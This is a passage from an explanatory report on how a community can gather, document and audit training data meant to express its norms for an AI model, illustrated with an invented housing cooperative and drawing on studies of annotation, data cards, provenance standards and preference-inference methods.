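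How much insiders agree also depends on the question. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) had people label the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them with many features of African American English. Three of the annotators were African Americans who speak it. Agreement among all the annotators was 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for pairs of people. Among the three insiders, it was 0.71 for anger but 0.48 for disgust.

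Dorn and colleagues used the insiders' labels to check emotion-detection software. SpanEmo, a popular program, wrongly found anger in 25% of the tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. This is strong evidence that outsiders' training data can misrepresent a group, but the check relies on labels from only one or two insiders for each dialect-heavy tweet. Dorn and colleagues call their labels "silver" instead of the usual "gold" because a small sample can't represent the whole group on something so subjective.

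One or two of the cooperative's sixty members could probably catch an example that wrongly describes a mourning visit as a party, but it would take many more of them to settle how late the visitors may stay.

### What majorities and averages erase

Most datasets keep only the label that most annotators chose for each item, so a five-to-nothing vote and a three-to-two vote look the same in the file. Suppose a fresh panel of five random members judges each of the cooperative's 30 mourning examples, and all of the sixty reject an answer that the other 540 accept. The sixty would hold a majority on fewer than 1% of the panels, and there is a 78% chance that they would not win the vote on any of the 30 examples. In that case, the finished file would not show that anyone had objected.

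Xu and Jurgens argue that how to combine labels is a moral choice as well as a technical one, since a single consensus can erase minority views. They describe methods that keep the disagreement. Some models predict the whole spread of answers, while jury learning predicts how each annotator would vote and lets whoever runs the system choose the make-up of the jury. They also warn against assuming that a person's group determines what that person thinks. A model that predicts "the minority view" from a few people's labels may be reproducing a stereotype.

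Combining answers to several questions can create a policy that nobody wants, just as an average can be a number that nobody chose. In the table, the cooperative has three camps of 200 members, and the sixty are all in the first. Each camp has a sensible policy for the weeks after a death.

| Camp | Nights a guest may stay | Visitors after ten? | Must the family warn neighbours? | May the office end a visit? |
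|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell us first, then do as you need | 14 | Yes | Yes | No |
| No formalities unless someone complains | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keep to the usual hours | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Average or majority** | **9** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

No camp holds the policy in the bottom row. The first camp accepted the duty to warn neighbours in exchange for being left alone, and the second accepted the office's power to end a visit in exchange for skipping the formalities. The combined policy imposes both burdens. A committee that collects judgments one example at a time will arrive at this policy even though no one proposed it.

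Group-aware consensus would not help much here, because each of the three yes-or-no items has one camp against it and the score would probably drop them all. The members might still accept the bottom row as a compromise if asked about it as a whole, but until they do, the committee can't describe it as their view. When the parts of a policy depend on one another, the committee should ask people to choose between complete policies, and keep the individual answers so that an auditor can see who wanted what.

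### Learning from what a community accepts

A group could avoid surveys by training a model on its members' behaviour. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, assume that communities reveal their norms through what they reply to, upvote and leave up. Their method is meant for groups for whom collecting explicit judgments would be too expensive or too painful, such as people with eating disorders.

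The method first turns every past post and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For a new post, it finds the most similar earlier posts (150 in the main tests) and collects the replies to them. It then scores a candidate reply r by how closely those k earlier replies crowd around it:

score(r) = (1/k) × Σ exp(−dⱼ² / 2σ²)

Here dⱼ is the distance from r to the j-th earlier reply, and σ sets how near a reply must be to count. A reply with many earlier replies nearby gets a high score. The method pairs high-scoring replies with low-scoring ones and trains a model to prefer the high-scoring reply in each pair, as if a person had chosen it.

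Gerard and Volkova tested the score on seven Reddit forums where votes showed which of two replies members had preferred. It identified the preferred reply 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on human preferences did so 65% to 80% of the time. The score nearly matched the model on the history forum (72% against 74%) but was well behind it on the cooking forum (57% against 72%).

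The researchers then trained models for eating disorder communities on three platforms and for Russian-language groups that document a war. The new method won roughly 54% to 59% of comparisons against standard fine-tuning on the same communities' posts, a real but small advantage. The judges were three language models, which the researchers had checked against experts on 200 examples. The communities' members did not judge the results.

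In the Reddit test, the pool of earlier replies included ones that members had liked less, and nothing marked them as such. The score therefore measured how typical a reply was, and typical replies come from the people who write most. Someone with 200 replies in the pool has 200 times as much influence on it as someone with one. Accuracy was also generally better where members agreed more strongly, so the method works worst on the disputes where a community most needs guidance.

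Gerard and Volkova warn that people who only read, people on the margins and people who have left contribute nothing to the signal, although the model may affect them. They also warn that the method may encode the values of whoever holds power. Organized voting could also poison the signal. They do not regard acceptance as endorsement or consent, and they would use the method only for analysis unless the community has consented and there is proper governance and a way to seek redress.

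If a family moved out of the cooperative after years of complaints about its visitors, the message board would still hold its neighbours' complaints but no recent posts from the family. The board might well hold enough text, since on the Reddit forums the score reached 95% of its best accuracy with between 50 and 1,450 training pairs. But Gerard and Volkova say that small or divided communities still need explicit human judgments, and the cooperative is both. The cooperative could use the score to learn what its active members treat as normal, then ask the rest whether they agree.

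### Paying people for their preferences

Large developers usually pay people to judge answers instead. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Meta hired them through a data-labelling company at $28 to $90 an hour. Each annotator chose the best of four answers and was supposed to go by their own opinion, not by what the company might want.

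The project's most useful lesson is that annotators can only express preferences among the answers they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. If all four answers are secular, a religious annotator can only pick the least unsuitable one, and the data will record that choice as a preference.

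Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. In English, the models' answers leaned so heavily towards secular values and self-expression that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, an average of 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. When they asked for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. An AI judge classified the answers, and it matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. The researchers used the second method to build the dataset. The cooperative's committee should likewise make sure that at least one draft reply to a bereaved family is one the sixty might have written.

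Finding the right people was harder. Zhang and colleagues wanted annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and they list what got in the way:

- Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, which left many tasks late or unfinished.
- The company could invite the right mix of people but could not make them take part. In India, 69% of the annotators were men.
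- India, France and Italy have little or no official data on ethnicity, so the researchers relied on substitutes such as language or immigration status.
- Everyone needed some English, because the instructions were in English and so were the written explanations that auditors checked. This probably excluded many people with less schooling.

Education was the hardest characteristic to balance. In the United States, only about 8% of the annotators had no schooling beyond secondary level. A second round of recruitment narrowed some gaps, and the researchers also selected a subset of 2,215 people whose overall mix of age, gender and ethnicity was within 10 points of the targets. They stress that even this subset is not fully representative.

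Differences in activity also skew the dataset. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, but one completed 249. Training on all the comparisons equally gives that person almost ten times the median influence. Because the dataset records which annotator made each choice, a developer can correct for this by giving each person the same total weight. The cooperative should also record which annotator made each judgment.

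No community appointed these annotators, despite the dataset's name. A cooperative that used the French portion to represent its French-speaking residents would be guessing that the annotators share their views.

### False participants

All these calculations assume that each reply comes from a different, real member of the group. In an open online survey, one person can reply many times. If 33 of 83 genuine replies (40%) support the ten o'clock rule, fifteen false replies in favour raise its support to 49%. The smaller the group, the fewer false replies this takes. If eight people reply on behalf of the sixty, someone with eight invented accounts can submit as many replies as they do.

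AI has also made it easy to fill in the written parts of a survey. During the 2025 collection for Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators who had repeatedly failed quality or performance checks. In the main phase, the reasons included pasting in explanations and suspected use of AI to write them. Some paid annotators probably do use AI this way, but the case doesn't show how often, because the use was only suspected and the researchers give no separate figure for it.

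Their other safeguards would catch careless people more reliably than machines. In the training phase, about 9% of the tasks were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the question. For example, a request for a school science essay might be followed by one essay, a recipe, a joke and an offer of a cruise. These tests would soon catch a person clicking at random, but not a current chatbot.

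Members who let a chatbot answer for them would also skew the results, probably towards the secular, self-expressive values that the 21 models favoured. The mourning customs would then seem to have less support than they really do. The committee needn't reject every reply with polished wording, though, because a member who uses a chatbot to translate her own opinion is still giving her opinion.

A group with a membership roll has defences that an open forum lacks. The committee can choose the sample itself and send each person a single-use code. Someone outside the committee should keep the list that links codes to names, so that the committee can confirm that each reply came from a member without learning who said what. After the survey closes, that person can contact 20 respondents at random and ask whether they took part. For the hardest questions, ten-minute conversations would be better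 than written answers, and would take about 14 hours for 83 people.

A code shows that a reply came from someone with access to a member's letter, but that person may not be the member. In some households one relative will fill in the form for everyone, and the young widow's father-in-law could easily use her code. The committee could let members answer in private at the house office, as they would in an election.

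Online forums can usually identify accounts but not the people behind them. A forum can require that an account be a year old or have a certain number of posts, which makes fake accounts harder to set up. But the same requirement excludes newcomers and people who only read, so the dataset draws on the forum's most active members rather than the whole community.

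## What can a data card show, and what can it not?

The cooperative's committee may have drawn its sample at random, sought out the sixty and checked that every reply came from a real member. A neighbouring cooperative that receives the 1,000 examples can't see that work in the file. It has to rely on the data card, a structured summary of where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is for. The people who made the dataset usually write the card too, so it is a self-declaration in ISO/IEC's terms.

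### What the standard forms ask

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their questions cover everything from why a dataset was made to how it is maintained. They ask dataset makers for the exact words people consented to, how anyone can revoke consent, and the outcome of any ethical review. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they opposed automating the form because filling it in by hand gives people a chance to notice problems and change course.

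The datasheet question that comes closest to establishing a mandate is who created the dataset and "on behalf of which entity". The committee would answer "the housing cooperative", but so could a chair who wrote all 1,000 examples alone without telling anyone. No follow-up question covers what the entity decided, how many people voted or who objected. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

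Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, describe who produced the text, who annotated it and what variety of language it uses. A data statement could show that all five drafters came from the 540, but not who had chosen them.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of questions for datasets labelled by many annotators, comes closest to recording dissent. It asks dataset makers to explain whose perspectives they favoured or screened out, how annotators disagreed, how individual answers became final labels, and whether annotators can withdraw their data later. In the paper's invented example, researchers pick several tweets that they all consider toxic and turn away any annotator who disagrees. This is a sensible way to keep out members of hateful forums, but the cooperative's committee could use the same test to exclude everyone who accepts late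 mourning visits, report the exclusion truthfully, and still complete the form. The recorded disagreements would also leave out members whom the committee never asked.

The paper also distinguishes tasks that should draw on annotators' own experience from tasks that should not, such as recording a platform's policies. The cooperative's card should include the instructions its reviewers received, so that readers can tell whether reviewers were checking fidelity to a rule ("Does this answer apply the guest rule?") or answering a question about members' norms ("Is this how neighbours should treat a bereaved family?").

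Data Cards, capitalized, are a specific format from Google. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe making 22 of them with 12 teams and settling on a template with 31 themes. They emphasize explanations that a reader could not infer from the data, such as why a team chose one source over another. Participants in their studies found most existing documentation opaque. Thirty experts could not name an exemplary piece, though they quickly named bad ones. Participants also wanted to know what the makers did not know, and whether information was missing because someone was withholding it or because nobody had it.

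Pushkarna and colleagues intend Data Cards for readers with access to technical expertise and recommend something simpler for people who only use the product. Most of the cooperative's members only use the product, so they also need a plain summary.

All of these forms can be changed. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) adds a few security questions to the datasheet. A group could add questions about its mandate in the same way, though it would still have to get someone to answer them.

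### What people fill in

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) checked 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories. It recorded whether each dataset's download page included certain information, but did not judge whether that information was correct. The study first appeared in 2023, so it describes documentation from that year or earlier.

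Ninety-five of the pages described tasks people had already used the data for. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two had information about consent. One dataset in the whole sample had information about ethical review, and 30 gave a contact for the owner. None explained what happens to older versions. Some of the missing information may have been in accompanying research papers, but someone who downloads a dataset may never open the paper.

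The repositories' forms made a large difference to what was documented. All 50 datasets from OpenML and the UCI repository came with a licence or terms of use, compared with 12 of the 25 from Hugging Face. The owner's contact appeared on 80% of the Kaggle pages and 4% of the UCI pages. Rondina and colleagues conclude that repository hosts can encourage better documentation through the fields they provide. A field for the authorizing decision would probably get more groups to record that decision, though some would fill it in without giving details.

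*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) tells those answers apart with 143 questions about dataset documentation, each with four possible answers: not applicable, no, yes, and yes with evidence or justification. If a document mentions that consent was voluntary, the answer is yes. If it also reproduces the message that participants received, the answer is yes with evidence. The scheme deliberately doesn't assess whether people were really free to refuse, so an auditor must read the message and judge that.

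*DICES Dataset* (2023), which presents safety ratings of chatbot conversations, reprints the raters' consent form. The form allows Google to use the data for "current and future Google technologies", among other purposes. A statement that the raters consented would have been true, but readers need the form to see how much the raters agreed to.

Evidence of a mandate is also more useful than a mention of one, because a reader can use it to find out if the claim is wrong. A data card that only mentions a mandate might say "The members authorized this dataset", whereas evidence would include the minutes, with the text of the motion and the vote count. If the motion covers guests, noise and repairs, a reader who has the minutes can see that fifty examples about inheriting a flat fall outside it.

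Hutiri and colleagues applied a much simpler form of their scheme to 114 datasets that include human voices. They scored broad categories, and a dataset earned a yes for consent if it got a yes on any one of nine consent questions. Their results are therefore the most favourable possible and do not show how many datasets supplied evidence. Even so, licensing and ownership was the only ethical category that more than half the datasets addressed, and naming any licence counted as addressing it. Datasets scraped from the web or derived from other datasets rarely addressed consent or privacy. None of the scheme's 143 questions is about whether a group authorized the collection.

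A listed licence may also be wrong. Hutiri and colleagues cite work by the Data Provenance Initiative, which traces AI training datasets to their sources. It found that dataset licences are often inconsistent and often break the terms of the sources or of individual records. An auditor can catch such errors by looking up the original licence. A false claim of mandate is harder to catch, because the only records that could contradict it may belong to the group that made it.

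### Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' data

Under the IEEE's standard 2890 on the provenance of Indigenous Peoples' data (IEEE, 2025), the record should disclose a people's relationships to the data and include information that helps them govern its present and future uses. Stephanie Russo Carroll, who chaired the working group, explains in *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard* (Baker, 2025) that provenance covers where data came from, how it moved and how it may have changed.

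The people in charge of the data have a duty to record this. In the document, "data actors" include devices, applications and organizations as well as humans, but Carroll says people are ultimately responsible. If a program turns an archive into training examples, whoever runs the program should record what it did.

The practice also covers historical collections, where the existing record may name the wrong people. Jane Anderson, the working group's vice chair, explains in the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process to codify world's* (2025) that outsiders became the copyright holders of photographs and recordings of Indigenous Peoples, and that people remember the outsiders' names. A datasheet for such a collection could correctly answer the "which entity" question with a museum's name and never mention the people in the pictures.

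IEEE also wants provenance embedded digitally, in fields that different databases can exchange. Ocean Networks Canada, which hosts ocean data, is testing something similar with the Local Contexts labels. *Embedding Indigenous Data Governance in Research Data Infrastructures through Local Contexts* (Ghafourian, Tippett and Ridsdale, 2026) describes putting the labels into the dataset's metadata (the structured description that accompanies it), its web page and the records behind its permanent identifier. People and software can then read them wherever the dataset appears. The pilot uses the organization's own data because many communities lack the capacity to take part yet. So far it tests the technology and includes no labels written by communities.

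Metadata can still get lost. Campolongo, Sokol and colleagues (2026) write in *From FAIR to AI-FAIR* that the chain of provenance often weakens or breaks as data pass from collectors to aggregators and then to models. Someone who copies the cooperative's examples into a larger file, for instance, might not copy the card with them.

IEEE 2890 is a recommended practice for keeping a record, and following it doesn't certify that the people concerned approved the dataset. A developer could follow it faithfully and record that nobody asked them. That record would still be useful, because it would give those people something specific to object to.

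When the Global Indigenous Data Alliance consulted on the draft, it collected participants' names, email addresses and affiliations to verify that each was a real person who was either Indigenous or authorized to represent an Indigenous community. A stated affiliation is fairly weak evidence of authorization, and confirmation from the community would be stronger.

### Machine-readable cards

A card written as ordinary prose is hard for software to search or compare. Croissant is a standard format that divides a dataset's description into labelled fields. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes ten core fields, such as name, creator and licence, and 20 "responsible AI" fields for matters such as collection, annotation and limitations. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support the format. NeurIPS, a major AI conference, required the responsible AI fields for every dataset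 submitted in 2026. This gives a small group a stronger incentive to document its data than most legal duties to publish data summaries do.

A platform can work out some fields from the files, but somebody has to supply the rest. Arda and colleagues used a language model to look for all 30 fields in 602 papers about datasets, most of them popular. The papers documented 19.2 fields on average. People checked the model's work on 102 of the papers. In those, about 12% of the core fields and 36% of the responsible AI fields had no documented value. Nobody checked its work on the other 500. Over 90% of the papers described limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave dates for the data collection. These figures can't be used to measure progress since Rondina's study, because it used different fields and looked at download pages instead of papers.

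The publisher field caused the most trouble. The human checkers agreed on it slightly less often than chance would predict, because some took it to mean the site hosting the data, others the place where the paper appeared, and others the authors' employer. For the cooperative's dataset, the publisher could be Hugging Face, the committee or the cooperative itself. If trained readers can't agree on who published a dataset, a single field for "authorized by" would need a careful definition. None of the 20 responsible AI fields is meant for recording a group's decision.

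Arda and colleagues have released a tool that drafts these records, arguing that nobody could document more than 500,000 public datasets by hand. That is a good argument for Hugging Face, but the cooperative has only one dataset, so Gebru's case for making people think as they write applies fully. A model could reasonably copy the turnout from the minutes, but it should not make up a reason for a decision that nobody explained.

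Software can also grade a card. In the system that Campolongo and colleagues built for ecological data, an AI agent finds the metadata, rates each item on a checklist and saves the evidence for human reviewers. A separate program then averages the ratings. Certifiers should save the evidence too, but they should not average the ratings, because a high rating for file format could then make up for a missing vote. They should treat the mandate as a separate requirement.

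### Hashes and signatures

A card is of little use if someone can quietly change the dataset after the card is written. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, makes such changes detectable. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint has 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or all 1,000 examples. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing "fourteen nights" to "four nights" in a single answer gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same fingerprint.

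A digital signature adds a person. The signer has two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The cooperative could use both tools like this:

1. The house secretary computes the dataset's fingerprint and writes it on the card.
2. Her software computes a fingerprint of the finished card and combines it with her private key to produce a signature.
3. The neighbouring cooperative checks the signature with her public key. If it is valid, someone holding her private key signed exactly this card.
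4. The neighbours compute the fingerprint of the dataset they received and compare it with the one on the card. If the two match, they have the dataset that the card describes.

Signing the card as well as fingerprinting the data stops anyone from attaching a new card with a better turnout.

These checks show that the files are unchanged and which key signed them. If the secretary signed a false turnout figure, the files will still pass. A chair acting alone could sign the dataset as easily as an elected committee could. Anyone can also create a key pair in the cooperative's name, so the neighbours need to get the public key from a source the signer doesn't control, such as the minutes of a general meeting. A key also keeps working after its holder's mandate has ended.

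The cooperative can give the signature its members' authority by having them vote on a motion that includes the fingerprint: "The meeting approves the dataset with the following fingerprint." The fingerprint identifies the file they voted on. Any correction, even removing one widow's letter, produces a new fingerprint, so the motion should list the changes that the committee may make without another vote.

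### A card for the cooperative

The card below is invented. The last column separates evidence from mere mentions.

| Entry | Text on the card | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | House-rules examples, version 1.0. 1,000 questions with answers. | The file and its SHA-256 fingerprint |
| Target population | The 600 members. Lodgers and grown-up children had no vote, and the dataset does not claim to express their norms. | Membership roll, which the secretary holds |
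| Authorizing decision | "The meeting appoints the five members listed in the minutes to write training examples for the house assistant on guests, noise and repairs." 10 March 2026. | Notice of the meeting and signed minutes |
| Scope and expiry | Training the cooperative's own assistant. Publishing the data or sharing the model needs another vote. The mandate ends on 10 March 2028. | The same minutes |
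| Turnout | 142 of 600 members voted: 97 for, 31 against, 14 abstaining. Nobody recorded how many of the sixty voted. | Signed count |
| Approval of the finished file | The general meeting has not voted on it. | None |
| Dissent | Twelve members objected that the sixty had no seat on the committee. A panel chosen by the sixty rejected four of the 30 mourning examples. The committee rewrote three and kept number 412 unchanged. | The objections in the members' own words and the panel's report |
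| Authorship | Members wrote 420 examples. A language model drafted the other 580, and members edited 460 of those. | A log of the writer or model, editor, source and date for every example |
| Consent | 26 examples adapt residents' letters. All the writers agreed to training. The committee did not ask them about publication. | Blank consent form. The secretary holds the signed copies. |
| Objections | Write to the house secretary, who is not on the committee. Three members from outside the committee will reply within 14 days and can suspend an example. | Motion setting up the procedure |

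The log entry for example 412 might read: "Drafted by the base model from the guest rule, 2 June. Edited by drafter B, 5 June. Rejected by the panel, 1 July. Kept by the committee, four votes to one, 8 July." The log should use codes instead of names, and the card should leave out the names of the twelve objectors unless they want to be named. People in the building see each other often, so publishing the names could discourage future objections.

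Some of these details are unflattering. The 97 votes in favour came from 16% of the membership, and 120 of the examples had no edits from any member. The committee overruled the panel on example 412, so the sixty people consulted had no veto. After reading this, a neighbouring cooperative might decide to copy the repair examples but write its own about mourning.

If the minutes are genuine, the card is good evidence that the committee had a mandate to write about guests. It is much weaker evidence about the norms of the 458 members who did not vote, and it can't show whether the 120 unedited answers follow the house rules. Most members will never open a log with 1,000 entries, so the secretary could pin one page to the notice board with the motion, the disputed answer and the address for objections.

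## How can an auditor test a dataset against its claimed authority?

To learn more than the cooperative's data card shows, an auditor has to open the file, read the cooperative's records and question its members. The easy checks should come first, because a failure there can make the laborious ones pointless.

### The file and the mandate

The auditor first checks the file against the fingerprint on the signed card. A match confirms that this is the right file, but not that anyone authorized it.

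To check the mandate, the auditor gets the notice, the motion and the count from the secretary, not the committee. The auditor then phones ten of the 142 people who voted, including a few of the 31 who voted against. They probably won't remember the count, but they will know whether the meeting took place and what it was about, and the opponents have the best reason to remember anything irregular. With ten calls, the auditor would detect an invented meeting but not a count that was wrong by five.

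The auditor then sorts all 1,000 examples by subject to find any that fall outside the motion, such as answers about inheriting a flat. This check does not measure the quality of the remaining examples.

### Tracing examples to their source

Before drawing any examples, the auditor writes down what counts as a fault, such as a missing source, a contributor who denies any involvement, or an answer that contradicts the rule it cites. The auditor then picks examples at random and traces each one to an adopted rule, a complaint file, a letter or a contributor. If the log lists a member as the writer, the auditor asks that member to confirm it. If the example adapts a letter, the auditor asks the resident who wrote the letter whether she agreed to its use.

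The number of examples to draw comes from acceptance sampling, which factories use to judge a batch of goods from a few items. If a share q of the dataset is faulty, the chance that n random examples all pass is about

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% or more of the dataset were faulty, a random sample of 59 examples would have at most a 4.85% chance of containing no faults. An auditor who finds no faults in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than 5% of the dataset is faulty. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean examples. Because the file has only 1,000 examples and the auditor never draws the same one twice, 57 and 258 would be enough. At ten minutes each, 59 examples take about ten hours to check and 299 take about 50.

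If one of the 59 examples fails, the auditor can't set it aside and draw another. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 examples, and the auditor has to choose that plan in advance.

A random sample can also miss a small subject. A sample of 59 examples has a 16% chance of including none of the 30 about mourning visits, so the auditor should check all 30. The 120 unedited answers need their own sample. If the auditor draws 47 of them and finds no faults, that would show that fewer than 5% of that group are faulty.

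Checking sampled examples against the adopted rules won't reveal what the committee left out of the file. If the house rules allow longer stays when the neighbours don't object, and no example mentions this, every example might still pass. The auditor therefore also has to start from the list of adopted rules and look for examples that apply each one.

By tracing the examples, an auditor can establish where they came from and whether they follow the rules, but not whether the group's members share the underlying norms.

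### The endorsement test

In an endorsement test, randomly chosen members judge randomly chosen examples. The cooperative's auditor could use the same split as in the earlier survey, with 40 of the sixty and 80 of the other 540. Each person reads 30 examples, 10 about mourning visits and 20 about other subjects, and answers one question about each: "Should the assistant give this answer in the house's name?" They can say yes, no or "I can't tell". This takes about 45 minutes per member, or 90 hours for all 120.

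Suppose the auditor sets a pass mark of 80% approval in advance and gets these results. The totals are weighted so that the sixty count as a tenth of the membership and the mourning examples as 3% of the file.

| Examples | The sixty | The other 540 | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 on mourning visits | 20% | 90% | 83% |
| 970 on other subjects | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| **All 1,000** | **86%** | **94%** | **93%** |

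The auditor can find the failure only by separating the results by subject and group at the same time. The dataset passes overall, at 93%. It also passes among the sixty, at 86%, because most of the examples they read were about leaking taps and bicycles in the hallway. The mourning examples pass too, at 83%, because the sixty are only a tenth of the vote.

Sampling error does not explain that 20%. One person's ten answers tend to resemble each other, so they are not ten independent opinions. But even if the auditor counts each of the 40 people as a single observation, the margin of error is about 7 points.

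Further breakdowns soon leave too few people in each group for a reliable percentage. The 40 might include only eight young women. If all eight rejected the answers about widows, the auditor would still have good reason to talk to them. Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent subgroups, each with a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail. The auditor should list the important subgroups before seeing any results, and should not publish figures for groups so small that neighbours could work out who said what.

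A member who answers "no" may think that the answer misapplies the guest rule, or may dislike the rule itself. A follow-up question can show which. The remedy depends on the reply, because the committee can correct an answer but only the general meeting can change a rule. The test also doesn't provide evidence of a mandate.

### Adding answers from elsewhere

Approval of 93% means little until the auditor knows what else the members would approve. The remedy is to mix other answers in with the committee's, without labels. Adding nine to each member's 30 would take about another quarter of an hour:

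- three from a neighbouring cooperative with different rules
- three that the base model wrote before any fine-tuning
- three of the committee's own answers with the advice reversed

If members approve the neighbours' answers 91% of the time, either they can't tell the two houses' norms apart or the norms differ little. The auditor could then certify that members accept the dataset, but not that it expresses anything particular to them. A fair comparison should use neighbours' answers on subjects where the two houses have adopted different rules. Everyone agrees that a leak should be reported, so approving a neighbour's answer about leaks doesn't show whether members can tell the norms apart.

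The base model's answers show whether the committee's work made a difference. If members like the base model's answers about repairs as much as the committee's, the repair examples may be unnecessary. The reversed answers identify people who aren't reading. An editor should first give all the answers the same length, layout and tone. Otherwise, members may recognise the committee's style instead of judging its norms.

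The auditor also needs answers that the sixty should approve, because they may be rejecting every mourning example to protest having no seat on the committee. The panel that the sixty chose could write three such answers. If the 40 approve those but reject the committee's, the committee's answers are probably at fault.

### New cases and CoVal

Members could approve every example in a dataset and still dislike the answers it implies for new questions. To test for this, the auditor collects questions the committee never saw, prepares several answers to each, predicts from the dataset which answer members will prefer, and then asks them.

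OpenAI tried a similar idea on a large scale with CoVal, the dataset of criteria it released in January 2026 from its public consultation. Hitzig and colleagues had participants rate six ready-made criteria for each prompt, plus any they wrote themselves, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Language models then removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, which left about 15,000 criteria across 986 prompts.

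An auditor can turn the criteria into a score. For each criterion an answer meets, the score rises or falls by the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with sixteen raters therefore counts only twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average rating. Dividing by the highest achievable total makes scores comparable across prompts.

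Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297, from 31 countries, were new. Each person ranked three answers to a prompt: the earlier crowd's favourite, a rewrite of it that added points from the criteria, and a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were similar for returning and new participants, which suggests that the criteria capture more than the tastes of the people who wrote them. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, ordering about 75% of pairs the same way. Combining many rankings cancels out individual differences, so a score can predict a group fairly well and still be a poor guide to any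 one member. Predictions were also much more reliable when the two scores were far apart.

These results are respectable, but the test was easier than the one the cooperative needs because it used new answers to existing prompts. Each criterion belongs to a single prompt, so an auditor can't use the criteria for the question about a brother's three-week stay to score an answer about a carer who sleeps over four nights a week. One of the three answers had also been written to satisfy the criteria. The cooperative's auditor should use questions that are new to everyone, ideally from complaints that reached the office after the committee finished.

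### What CoVal's short version leaves out

CoVal comes in a full version, which keeps criteria that conflict, and a core version with up to four criteria per prompt. To make the core version, language models and human reviewers first reworded every criterion so that its average rating was positive. They merged duplicates, then chose the highest-rated criteria that were compatible with one another. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

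Suppose all 600 members of the cooperative rate the criterion "Tell mourners that they may receive visitors late." The sixty give it 10 and everyone else gives it −4. The average is −2.6, so the rewording step turns the criterion into something like "Do not tell mourners that they may receive visitors late", with a rating of 2.6. Only this reversed version can now enter the short list, although the original is what the sixty want most.

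Compatibility is the other filter. One CoVal prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is that the response should give the Islamic context that explains why people accept the practice, and another is that it should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core version includes neither. Its four criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, so they don't show that participants disagreed about religion.

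The core version still matched the crowd's ranking about as well as the full one did (0.76 against 0.75). But the crowd's ranking is an average, and a test that treats the majority's view as the right answer can't detect the loss of a minority's view. For the cooperative, the auditor should calculate how well the dataset predicts the preferences of the sixty alone.

### Inferring principles from choices

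If the committee claims that its choices follow the house rules, an auditor can infer the principles that would explain those choices and compare them with the rules. This requires pairs of answers with a preferred answer in each. If the cooperative has only example answers, the auditor can pair each one with the base model's answer to the same question and treat the committee's as preferred. The inferred principles then describe how the committee's answers differ from the base model's.

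Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this in five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite answer".
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the software counts how often it picks the real winner.
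5. The software discards principles that do not help or rarely apply, and ranks the rest.

A language model tests the finished list of inferred principles by using it to try to reproduce the original choices. One trial used 30 pairs built from three arbitrary rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The inferred principles were often close to the real rules, and a model reproduced the choices better with them than without them. A harder trial reversed people's choices between chatbot answers. A model using its own standards matched 34% of the reversed choices, while one using the inferred principles matched 61%.

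An auditor can also use the method to run something close to a control with another group's norms. Findeis and colleagues inferred a constitution for each of two groups of people born in different regions. Each constitution explained its own group's choices better than the other's. One group seemed to want concise answers and the other more detail. However, the samples were only 30 and 80 pairs, and the researchers tested each constitution on the same choices they had inferred it from, which makes the fit look better than it is.

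By default, the method's last step discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs. Mourning visits make up 3% of the cooperative's examples, so a principle about them would be discarded even if the committee had followed it every time. The auditor should run the method separately on those 30 examples.

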